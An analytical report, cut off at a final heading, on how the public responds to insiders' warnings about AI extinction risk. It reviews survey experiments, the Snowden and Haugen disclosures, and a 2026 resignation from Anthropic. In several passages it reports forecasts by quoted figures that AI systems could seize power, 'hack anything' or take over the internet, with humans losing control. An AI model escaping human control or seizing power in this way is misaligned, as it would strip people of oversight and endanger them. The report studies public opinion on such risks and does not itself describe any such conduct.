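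Studies that ask people to report their own change of mind find larger changes. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants said they became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after a three-minute article about superintelligence. Such reports proved unreliable in the death penalty experiments. Even careful questions can give puzzling answers. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a small poll on arguments for AI risk whose results were so confusing that the group ended up running four versions.

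### Which warnings people find compelling

In an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans, extinction was the least compelling of six themes for messages about AI. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages for the study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trump voters responded relatively well to messages about weapons of mass destruction.

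The study ranked 18 messages against each other, so one had to come last even if all of them would have changed minds. It had no control group and didn't measure participants' beliefs before and after. Its results therefore don't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's, because a warning of extinction can make people think AI is more dangerous and still be worse than a warning about jobs at getting them to sign a petition. The two lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so persuading people to act was the outcome they cared about.

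Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They didn't test these explanations, and they acknowledge that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion although its subject was mass death. They think it did so because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. If that is right, an insider's forecast should be more persuasive when the audience can connect it to something that has happened. That would fit Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), in which focus groups needed a real incident before catastrophe seemed plausible.

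*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports that 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia became more concerned after reading any of several stories about AI harm. Stories about identifiable people raised concern more than stories about statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Forecasts of extinction don't give readers a particular person to picture, even though the readers themselves would be among the victims.

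FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to turn attention away from "fear and hype" and begin by explaining how AI works. The institute's research included survey experiments, with a sample of 8,255 American adults, according to its *Methods Supplement* (2026). But the advice is meant to get people to see harm from AI as systemic and regulation as legitimate, so it may not help campaigners who mainly want the public to take extinction seriously.

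### The Harvard audience

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the dangers of superhuman AI. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, so he is not an insider at an AI company. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and others. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

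Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report on an event attended by about 180 people, 89 of whom completed anonymous surveys both before and after. The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 gave the same answer both times.

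| How much people had already heard about the risk | Number of people | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it may be due to chance. The difference between newcomers and people who had heard a great deal is more convincing. All the groups began with similar estimates, so newcomers didn't move further because they started lower. A simpler explanation is that the arguments were new to them. Someone who already knows an argument has presumably taken it into account, so hearing it again should add little.

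Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.80 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole audience. This result comes closest, of all those in these studies, to showing undecided people making up their minds.

The audience at Soares's talk is still a poor guide to the public, because these people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before he spoke, they already put the chance of catastrophe at about 50% on average. AI researchers gave a median answer of 5% in a 2023 survey that asked a similar question, without the assumption about unimpeded companies. People who attend such a talk are probably also more willing to be persuaded than undecided voters who come across the same argument on their phones.

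The study also had no comparison group. People who have just spent an hour listening to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey, and newcomers may feel it most. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers. An independent team could fix most of these problems by inviting a random sample of adults and assigning half of them to a lecture on something else.

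AI experts in another study also showed no clear change in concern. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, 87 of whom continued past a reading task. Each was randomly assigned one of four texts. One, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, was the closest thing in these experiments to an insider's warning. Two others were by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change could have been due to chance. With about 22 people per text, the study could detect only a large effect, so the result doesn't show that experts ignore insiders.

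### Frightening people who can do nothing about it

A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's attitudes or behaviour by frightening them, like a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet. According to a theory the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992, people who see or hear one first judge how serious the threat is and whether it could affect them. If they are frightened enough, they then consider whether they can do anything that would help. If they think they can, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise, they may try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is exaggerating.

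On this theory, an insider's warning could fail because it is frightening. A reader who is told that AI may kill everyone by 2030 can't stop AI development the way a smoker can stop smoking.

The evidence for this kind of failure is weaker than the theory suggests. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles, with about 27,000 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. At that size, a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person from the comparison group about 58% of the time. Messages worked better if they described a severe danger that was likely to affect the audience, told people what would help, or recommended something they needed to do only once. The team found no conditions in which fear appeals backfired.

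Extinction warnings meet some of these conditions. No danger is more severe than extinction, and it would affect everyone. People can respond with a single action, such as phoning a member of Congress, though that is much less certain to work than a vaccination. More importantly, smokers generally accept that lung cancer exists, so a health campaign can concentrate on getting them to act, whereas an AI warning first has to convince people that the danger is real. The average effect of health messages is weak evidence of how often that succeeds.

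A master's student at the University of Oxford tested fear appeals about AI in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. One group read a frightening article about catastrophic risk, another read a more hopeful one about efforts to prevent it, a third read a mixture, and a fourth, the control group, read nothing. The frightening article had the largest effect on how dangerous people thought AI was. Of those who read it, 9% chose the highest of seven levels of extinction risk, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also about a third as likely as the control group to choose the lowest level, so the article probably influenced some people who would otherwise have been firm sceptics.

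All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator by similar amounts. The hopeful one did at least as well as the frightening one, partly because its readers had more faith that regulation would work, which fits Witte's theory. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause the most. Its readers also said they were somewhat more likely to look for more information about the subject and discuss it, rather than avoid it. The student wrote only one article of each kind and called the work highly imperfect, so the differences in the articles' effects might come from something other than fear or hope.

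People may avoid warnings before they read them. These experiments couldn't detect that, because the researchers showed the message to people who had agreed to take a survey. Trippenbach and colleagues note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after famous warnings, but that could be because people can't bear the subject or because it doesn't interest them.

### Believing a warning and making it a priority

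In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A few days later Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, surveyed 2,407 American adults and estimated that 59% of the public agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. When the question asked whether people *supported* the statement, 18% were neutral, so the share who appeared undecided depended partly on the wording.

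Agreement with the statement did not come with much anxiety. Rethink Priorities estimated that, in their daily lives, 68% of adults worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. The figure was 72% in a Rethink Priorities (2023) poll from April, before the statement. Everyday worry had evidently changed very little after some of the industry's best-known people jointly warned of extinction.

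The people who disagreed had different reasons. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* found that 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction and 8.8% thought AI would stay under human control. Others said different problems were more important or urgent. Strong new evidence from an insider might persuade someone who doubts the danger, but it would be less useful with someone who already accepts that AI could be dangerous and thinks war or climate change should come first.

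Pollsters have used the same sentence since then with very different groups. According to Kestin and Soares, 70% of 1,001 voters agreed with it in July 2023, as did about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. At the Harvard event, 93% agreed beforehand and 96% afterwards, with strong agreement rising from 73% to 85%. The groups were too different for these figures to form a trend. People can also agree that AI is a priority without ranking it above anything else, and few voters ranked it that highly in the poll Jain reported.

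None of these experiments shows that a warning makes voters rank AI higher among the issues they care about. In earlier rounds, Hoes and Gilardi included questions about other social problems, AI policies and a petition, but their article focuses on what people think AI can do. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would get people to act but did not measure what they believed. A campaigner who wants people both to believe a warning and to act on it therefore has to combine results from separate studies and assume that the same people would do both, which is uncertain.

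### How long do the effects last?

Nobody knows whether these changes of mind last a week. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions in the same survey that showed people the headlines, as did the *Science Communication* experiment. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience right after the event. Field notes that the expert survey didn't assess lasting change.

Research on other subjects gives some reason to expect the effect of a warning to fade. In Berinsky's experiment on the "death panels" rumour, part of the effect of a Republican senator's denial had disappeared a week later. The effect of a warning about AI might last longer, because fewer people hold settled views on AI than on health reform, or it might fade faster, because fewer people think about AI every day.

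National polls don't suggest that warnings have a large cumulative effect, since concern about extinction barely changed in YouGov's polls between 2023 and 2026. The effects may have faded, or the warnings may mostly have reached people who were already worried.

### What this means for undecided people

The Harvard survey could have reported results for undecided people separately, because it asked everyone how confident they were before the talk began. Only 17% were very or completely confident. But Kestin and Soares report changes by familiarity with the subject, not by earlier confidence. An undecided person may have never thought about AI, or may have read ten books about it and still be unable to choose a side. The results suggest that an insider has a better chance of persuading someone who is new to the subject.

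The larger experiments compared separate groups instead of measuring each person's views before and after, so they don't show who changed their mind. Roughly one adult in six is undecided by a strict definition, and two in five by a looser one. If the smaller group had produced the whole 0.25-point rise in Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, its members would have had to move by an average of about 1.5 points, and someone in the middle of a five-point scale can rise by only two. Some people with opinions probably moved as well, as opposed groups did in the experiments on gun control. The larger group could have produced the whole rise by moving about 0.6 points on average, so undecided people could account for most of the change or for no more than their proportionate share.

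Many people with no firm view may also start well below the middle. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 survey, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 15%, but the most common answer was around 1%. Someone who starts at 1% and trusts an insider as much as Anna did would move to about 4%, and would probably still tell a pollster that extinction is unlikely.

No participant in the *Science Communication* experiment read both articles, and the researchers list testing the two together as future work. Undecided readers of a resignation post are likely to see the company's response within a day or two, and they may form different views from people who saw only the warning.

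## Did earlier insider disclosures divide the public by party?

People in an experiment answer questions a few minutes after reading a warning, but after a real disclosure, politicians and commentators argue for months. That gives party supporters time to learn which side to take. Pollsters closely followed two such arguments, over Edward Snowden in 2013 and Frances Haugen in 2021. In these polls, none of which was about AI, Democrats and Republicans agreed about some parts of each case and disagreed about others.

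Polls about insiders often don't distinguish between three judgements: whether the disclosure is true, whether the insider was right to make it, and what should happen next. A person can believe that a leaked document is genuine, that the practice it describes should stop, and that the leaker should go to prison.

### Edward Snowden and the NSA

In June 2013 Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), disclosed that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. The administration of President Barack Obama, a Democrat, defended the programme.

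Democrats and Republicans had almost identical opinions of Snowden's NSA leak. Pew Research Center's *Public Split over Impact of NSA Leak, But Most Want Snowden Prosecuted* (2013) describes a survey of 1,512 adults on 12–16 June. About half of each party said the leak served the public interest, and 59% of each wanted the government to prosecute Snowden. They disagreed more about the surveillance itself, with 58% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans approving of it.

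Age mattered far more than party. Among people under 30, 60% said Snowden's leak served the public interest, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Within the parties, liberal Democrats (57%) and Republicans who agreed with the Tea Party, a conservative movement (56%), were the most likely to say so, while fewer than half of the more moderate people in either party did. ABC News' *Attitudes Shift Against Snowden; Fewer than Half Say NSA is Unjustified* (2013) attributes the lack of a party split to conflicting pressures on each party's supporters. Republicans usually stress security but disliked Obama's administration, while Democrats supported the administration but usually stress security less.

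| Opinion | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government is also collecting what people say in calls and emails | July 2013 | 58% | 64% | 6 |
| The leak served the public interest | June 2013 | 50% | 49% | 1 |
| The government should prosecute the leaker | June 2013 | 59% | 59% | 0 |
| The government should prosecute the leaker | January 2014 | 62% | 54% | 8 |
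| Approve of the surveillance | June 2013 | 58% | 45% | 13 |
| Approve of the surveillance | January 2014 | 46% | 37% | 9 |

The first row comes closest to showing whether people thought Snowden was telling the truth, though it measures whether they believed the government. Obama and other officials insisted that the programme gathered only "metadata", such as phone numbers and email addresses. Pew Research Center's *Few See Adequate Limits on NSA Surveillance Program* (2013) reports that most people in both parties didn't believe this. In the same July survey, 57% of Democrats approved of the programme, so at least 15% of Democrats must have approved of it while thinking that it went further than Obama admitted.

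Opinion of Snowden himself worsened during 2013. In ABC News' *Most Back NSA Surveillance Efforts* (2013), 43% supported charging him with a crime. That share rose to 53% in July and was 52% in November. ABC News' *Many View NSA Intrusions as Unjustified* (2013) adds that the share who thought he had harmed national security rose from 49% in July to 60% in November. In the November poll, 55% said he had done the wrong thing and 37% the right thing, but among people under 30, 56% said he had done the right thing.

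Some of these numbers depend heavily on wording. ABC News and Pew Research Center both polled people on 12–16 June, but support for prosecution was 11 points higher in Pew's poll, which asked about "the person responsible for leaking the classified information" without naming Snowden. On other questions, most people didn't take a side. In Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2013), from the same month, 12% called Snowden a hero and 21% a traitor, so about two-thirds chose neither.

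Public approval of the surveillance also fell, from 50% in July 2013 to 40% in January 2014, according to Pew Research Center's *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (2014). It had fallen in both parties since June. But an insider can evidently turn people against a practice without persuading them to excuse his own conduct. Among those who disapproved of the surveillance, 45% wanted Snowden prosecuted and 43% did not. About a quarter of all adults therefore both disapproved of the surveillance and wanted him prosecuted.

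### How the parties changed places on surveillance

By 2006, news reports had revealed that the NSA, under the Republican president George W. Bush, was listening to some Americans' international calls without court approval. Republicans mostly defended this and Democrats mostly objected. By June 2013, Democrats were more supportive of surveillance than Republicans were.

| Opinion | Democrats, 2006 to 2013 | Republicans, 2006 to 2013 | Independents, 2006 to 2013 |
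|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA's surveillance is acceptable* | 36% to 64% | 75% to 52% | — |
| I would feel my privacy had been violated if the government had my records | 77% to 53% | 28% to 68% | 61% to 69% |
| News media should report secret methods of fighting terrorism | 59% to 45% | 26% to 43% | 53% to 51% |

*The two questions described different programmes.

The first row overstates the reversal because the two questions differed. According to Pew Research Center's *Majority Views NSA Phone Tracking as Acceptable Anti-terror Tactic* (2013), the 2006 question was about listening to suspects' calls and reading their emails without court approval, while the 2013 question was about secret court orders for the phone records of millions. A Democrat who cared mainly about court approval could consistently object to Bush's programme and accept Obama's. A Republican who didn't mind surveillance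 of suspects could likewise object to the collection of millions of people's records.

The privacy question is better evidence, although its wording also changed slightly. Republicans rose by 40 points and Democrats fell by 24, while independents, who had no president of their own in either year, rose by only eight. If the new wording or the new programme had caused these shifts, Democrats and Republicans should have moved in the same direction, and independents should have moved a lot too.

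The share of adults who called themselves Republicans also fell, from about 28% in 2006 to 23% in June 2013. But even if everyone who left had been untroubled about privacy, their departure would have raised the share of Republicans who were troubled about it only from 28% to about 34%.

The most obvious explanation is that voters took cues from their party's politicians on whether to support or oppose the programme. Trust could produce the same result, since a Republican may reasonably think that a database of phone records is safe only with a president he trusts. Among Tea Party Republicans who thought the government was using the data for something besides investigating terrorism, 32% said, without prompting, that it was for political ends or to target opponents. The polls can't separate cues from trust, because a change of president alters both.

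Copying politicians also can't fully explain the public's views. The parties didn't switch sides on whether journalists should report secret methods. Instead, the gap between them shrank from 33 points in 2006 to two points in 2013. If Republicans had simply wanted to embarrass a Democratic president, they would have come to favor this reporting in 2013, but 51% still said the media should not do it.

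### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave internal company documents to the *Wall Street Journal*, which published them in September 2021. They included research suggesting that Instagram, which Facebook owns, made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. She testified to a Senate committee on 5 October. The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's to blame for misinformation?* shows Republican Marsha Blackburn and Democrat Richard Blumenthal listening to her.

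Many people heard little or nothing about Frances Haugen's testimony. In Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2110047* (2021), a survey of 2,200 adults on 8–12 October, 21% had heard a lot about it and 25% nothing at all. More people (34%) had heard a lot about a six-hour outage of Facebook's services the day before she testified. Awareness of the testimony differed only moderately by party, with 65% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans saying they had heard "a lot" or "some".

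Those who did have an opinion mostly believed Haugen. In Leger's *Facebook, the Whistleblower Claims and the Outage* (2021), 59% of Americans thought her claims were true. Her claims also fitted a poor opinion of the company. In Morning Consult's *Facebook's Whistleblower Said the Company Does Too Little to Protect Users* (2021), 60% agreed that it did too little, and 19% said it did enough. Morning Consult did not ask whether Haugen had been right to take the documents, so its results show what the parties thought of Facebook and its regulation, but not what they thought of her.

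The parties' views varied by proposal. The table shows the share who strongly or somewhat supported each proposal, except in the fourth row, which shows the share who said Facebook had too little regulation.

| Opinion, October 2021 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook should raise the minimum age for an account | 75% | 71% | 4 |
| Congress should protect children more on social media | 82% | 77% | 5 |
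| Congress should create a body to investigate Facebook's algorithms | 71% | 59% | 12 |
| Facebook does not have enough regulation | 50% | 37% | 13 |
| Facebook should remove more misinformation, hate speech and violent or illegal content | 80% | 55% | 25 |

Other polls found both larger and smaller party gaps on regulation. A Quinnipiac University poll that finished on 4 October, the day before Haugen's testimony, found that 59% of Democrats but only 36% of Republicans wanted more government regulation of social media. A month later, a CNN poll reported by KVIA, a Texas television station, found that 55% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans supported more regulation of Facebook. The two results are hard to compare because Quinnipiac asked about social media platforms in general, while CNN asked about one unpopular company. According to The Hill's *3 in 4 say Facebook is making society worse*,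 CNN also surveyed only 1,004 people, too few to measure a party gap precisely. The smaller gap in CNN's poll therefore doesn't show that Haugen brought the parties together.

### Agreement for different reasons

Both parties could welcome Haugen's disclosure because nearly everyone worried about harm to children. Her complaints about misinformation appealed more to Democrats, who wanted Facebook to remove more of it. Many Republicans thought Facebook already removed too much content, especially from conservatives. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, noted that prominent Republican critics such as Senator Ted Cruz thought the main problem with social media was different from the one most people in the poll wanted fixed.

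People could agree that Facebook was full of misinformation but disagree about which posts were false. In AP-NORC's *Americans agree misinformation is a problem, poll shows*, 79% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats said social media companies bore a good deal of the responsibility for spreading misinformation. But 61% of Republicans said the government was responsible for a lot of it too, compared with 38% of Democrats.

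Haugen (2021), in *Statement of Frances Haugen*, put transparency first, asking for "full access to data for research not directed by Facebook". Voters who suspected Facebook of censoring conservatives and voters who suspected it of harming teenagers could both want this access. They would be more likely to disagree once researchers had the data and Congress had to write a rule.

Critics could also exploit the difference between the parties. Berezin's *Regulating Facebook* describes an experiment that a message-testing firm ran on 17 and 18 November 2021 with 1,199 adults. Some read a message in which the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro called Haugen "a partisan activist", said she had donated to Democrats, and urged Congress to reject her proposals, while a comparison group read an unrelated message. The attack cut support for regulating Facebook by 20 points among Donald Trump's voters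 and had no real effect among Joe Biden's. When Trump voters then read a Republican senator's message about Facebook's harm to children, the drop disappeared.

The true effect could be much smaller or larger than 20 points, because each of the experiment's six groups probably had fewer than a hundred Trump voters. The attack also argued against "burdensome" regulation, so it isn't clear how much of the damage came from calling Haugen a Democrat. Berezin concludes that the effect "wasn't durable", but participants read the senator's message straight after the attack. The result suggests that an ally can counter the charge, but the experiment didn't test how long the effect lasts if nobody does. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, accusing ChatGPT of party bias worked on both parties, probably because each participant read that the chatbot favoured the other side. Shapiro's attack gave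 only Republicans that reason to distrust Haugen.

Republican support for more regulation of technology companies fell sharply between April 2021 and spring 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Support for more regulation of tech companies has declined in U.S* (2022). Among conservative Republicans, the share who wanted more regulation dropped from 59% to 35%, and the share who wanted less rose from 11% to 36%. Support also fell among liberal Democrats, from 70% to 58%, but they mostly shifted to saying the current level was about right.

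The attacks on Haugen may have contributed, but the first survey took place five months before her documents appeared, so the decline could have started earlier. The second survey took place while Elon Musk was trying to buy Twitter and promising less moderation of posts. By then 92% of Republicans thought it likely that social media companies censored political views they disliked, compared with 66% of Democrats. Axios' *Regulation nation* (2022) reports, however, that over a longer period, from 2018 to 2022, support for stricter regulation of large technology companies rose from 23% to 31% among Republicans and from 27% to 39% among Democrats. Both findings could be right if support peaked around 2021.

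### When does a disclosure become partisan?

Snowden and Haugen suggest three conditions that make a party split more likely, though two well-polled cases can't prove any of them.

When a disclosure embarrasses the government, supporters of the president's party have a reason to defend what was revealed, which fits the surveillance polls well. Facebook was a private company, so neither party had to defend its record. Republicans did have to decide whether to trust a government under Biden to regulate it, but he was already president in April 2021, when most conservative Republicans wanted more regulation. A change of president therefore can't explain why they later changed their minds.

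Early signals from party leaders also seem to matter. Senators from both parties criticised Facebook after Haugen's disclosures, so Republican voters had no simple cue to reject her. Shapiro's attack gave them one, but in the experiment a Republican senator could cancel its effect. In Snowden's case the cues conflicted. For example, Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, suggested boycotting the Winter Olympics in Russia if Russia helped Snowden, although Republican voters were less supportive than Democrats of the surveillance Snowden had exposed.

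A disclosure is also more likely to divide people if it supports a complaint that one party already has. The largest gap between the parties in Morning Consult's table is on removing content, where many Democrats shared Haugen's complaint and many Republicans had a conflicting one. The smallest gaps are on protecting children, which neither party opposed.

An ABC News poll from June 2013 shows the limits of these conditions. In it, 73% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported the NSA's surveillance programme, a gap of 24 points. Yet 65% of all adults wanted Congress to hold hearings on it, including more than six in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents. The partisan divide depended on the question, even though the respondents, the disclosure and the president were the same. A likely reason is that people could ask for hearings without deciding whether the surveillance was wrong,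 and that both supporters and opponents could expect the hearings to prove them right.

### What is different about AI

Snowden and Haugen both revealed things that had already happened. People could argue about whether the NSA's programme was justified, but few had reason to doubt that it existed. Nobody can yet check an AI insider's forecast of catastrophe, so people have more reason to rely on a trusted politician's opinion of it. That could make AI warnings easier to turn into a party issue than either earlier disclosure. Outsiders can, however, examine incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, much as they could examine Haugen's documents.

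However, many voters don't yet know what their party thinks about AI. In September 2026, a large share of Republicans were unsure about Trump's AI policy. Republicans in 2006 had a more familiar position to defend, because they had heard their president's case for fighting terrorism for more than four years.

Trust in AI may already depend on which party holds the presidency, as views of surveillance did. In Rutgers University's surveys, Republicans overtook Democrats in confidence in AI after Trump returned to the White House. If the surveillance pattern holds, the parties could switch again under the next Democratic president, even if insiders' warnings don't change.

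## How did the September 2026 resignation from Anthropic divide its audience?

Jacob Coxon's resignation divided politicians only partly along party lines. Democrats led the calls for new AI rules, but several prominent Republicans joined them, while President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax. Commentators on the left and the right suspected a hidden motive, though they disagreed about whose it was. The case is unusual because Anthropic did not attack Coxon. One of its senior scientists said he was right, and its chief executive largely agreed.

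Most of the evidence is what journalists, politicians and commentators wrote, so it shows how people argued in public better than it shows how many Americans believed Coxon.

### What Coxon wrote

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, Coxon published seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing to build AI that can improve itself and were "gambling with our lives".

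Readers could accept some of his claims and reject others. He predicted that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and acquire real power. He also reported that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives sound calmer in public than in private. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI's abilities, but he was hopeful that American companies could agree to slow down.

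Coxon expected to be accused of fear marketing and denied that the warning was a "marketing stunt". He also tried to explain why people who fear AI keep building it. In his account, many at OpenAI haven't fully absorbed what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff have but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly.

The thread had 104 million views the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026). By 13 September it had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to *I Agree With Jacob*, by the blogger paddo (2026). It had 173 million views on 25 September, so about 60% of those came within the first day.

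Huamani (2026) wrote in *'Gambling with our lives'* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but reports sometimes treat views as people, and someone who sees a post three times can add three views. The posts also received only about one like for every 214 views. Most people never press the like button, and those who do may admire Coxon's courage rather than agree with his forecast.

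### How long did he work at Anthropic?

Coxon probably worked at Anthropic for six to ten weeks. The three years he mentioned cover his time at both companies, although Fortune's headline on Huamani's story could lead readers to think he spent them all at Anthropic.

Other accounts disagree about how long Coxon worked at Anthropic. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, found reports ranging from six weeks to four months. paddo gives four months but also a start date of July 2026, which he credits to the Daily Caller, a conservative news site. These can't both be right, because someone who started on 1 July would have been there for just under ten weeks by 8 September. A July start does fit the six-week figure, which would mean he arrived around 28 July.

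His short stay weakens some of his claims more than others. He had little time to learn how Anthropic makes decisions, and his job was to build models rather than study their safety. But he had worked in the industry for three years, mostly at OpenAI, so he had a much better basis for describing what AI researchers say to each other.

The length of Coxon's stay also affects how much he gave up. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he risked shares he had already earned. Coxon left Anthropic before his first shares vested. In the popular account that Goertzel retells, they were two months from vesting. With a stock market listing approaching, staying those two months could have earned him a lot of money. His departure is therefore still some evidence of his sincerity, although he gave up a future gain rather than something he already had.

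### The colleagues who agreed with him

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), backed Coxon within hours. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

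Senior people at OpenAI also expressed concern, but they didn't all endorse what Coxon had said. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution", a view someone could hold without accepting Coxon's forecast or his criticism of the companies. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, went further. Axios quotes him as expecting people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment.

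Anthropic's official statement to CBS was more conventional, and mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Then, on 12 September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argued that slowing down might give alignment research an extra year or two, which could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him."

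Amodei's essay was also alarming. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, reports that Amodei thought AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wanted leading companies to give outside evaluators employee-level access and to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.

Amodei and Coxon disagreed about how much to slow AI development. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Legum calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and sees no substantive sign that Anthropic is restraining its own work. In paddo's view, both men accept that the technology is dangerous, and their real dispute is about who should control it.

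### How the same endorsement persuaded some readers and put off others

People at Anthropic agreed with Coxon, and his readers had to decide why. This differed from cases where a company denies an insider's accusation and the public can ask which of them is telling the truth.

Hopkins, who writes a newsletter, thought Hubinger's endorsement mattered more than the resignation, and stressed that nobody at Anthropic had denied what Coxon said. Similarly, paddo argued that a resignation is only "one person's claim", and that Hubinger's support turned it into a disclosure.

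They have a good case about Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs. Coxon said that people who build AI are afraid of it, and Hubinger can speak first-hand about his own fears. Hubinger's reply is weaker evidence that the fears are justified, since colleagues often draw on the same information. It also doesn't confirm that executives are more frightened in private than in public. Amodei, for one, had already told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

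Other readers were suspicious of the endorsement because Hubinger still worked at Anthropic. They assumed that the company either wanted him to make it or had lost control of its message.

An example with invented numbers shows how both reactions can be reasonable. Dana and Eli each start out thinking the resignation is equally likely to be a sincere protest or company publicity. Dana thinks a senior colleague would publicly support a sincere protest 30% of the time but would join a publicity stunt only 10% of the time, because no sensible company would advertise that its product could kill customers. After reading Hubinger's reply, she sees a 75% chance that the protest is sincere. Eli expects companies to keep their staff quiet unless the message helps them, so he puts the figures at 10% for a sincere protest and 30% for a publicity stunt, and ends up at 25%. They draw opposite conclusions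 from the same reply because they have different beliefs about how companies behave.

Evidence of when Anthropic's researchers have publicly contradicted the company could help settle their disagreement. Hubinger's reply would look normal if they often did so when the company had nothing to sell, while Eli would have a stronger case if they spoke out only before fundraising.

The endorsement may also have helped the thread spread. paddo thinks it was the main reason Coxon reached so many more readers than earlier dissenters, while Lichtenberg mostly credits public anger about AI. View counts can't show who is right, because Hubinger replied so soon that hardly anyone had time to react to the resignation alone. The Wall Street Journal had also published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post.

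### Was it publicity for the share sale?

The main evidence for this theory is timing. Anthropic was weeks away from an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, which could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Jones, the critic who accused the industry of crying wolf, complains that when someone announces a new catastrophe, he can't tell whether it is real or whether "an IPO lurks around the corner".

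Some writers suspected a stunt with a different purpose. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026), published on 10 September on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, linked the warnings to a push for new regulations.

The theory fits Anthropic better than it fits Coxon, who gave up his chance to profit from the listing. Anthropic could still have benefited from a warning it hadn't planned, and its leaders could have agreed with him partly for that reason.

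If this was advertising, it was risky. David Sacks, one of Trump's advisers, responded by calling for a halt to the share sale. But the warnings caused no obvious collapse in the valuation people were discussing. Axios mentioned $2 trillion in the week of the resignation, and a senator cited a similar figure on 5 October. These two rough figures can't show whether the warnings helped or hurt, since investors also had Anthropic's revenue and products to consider.

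### Was it an organised campaign?

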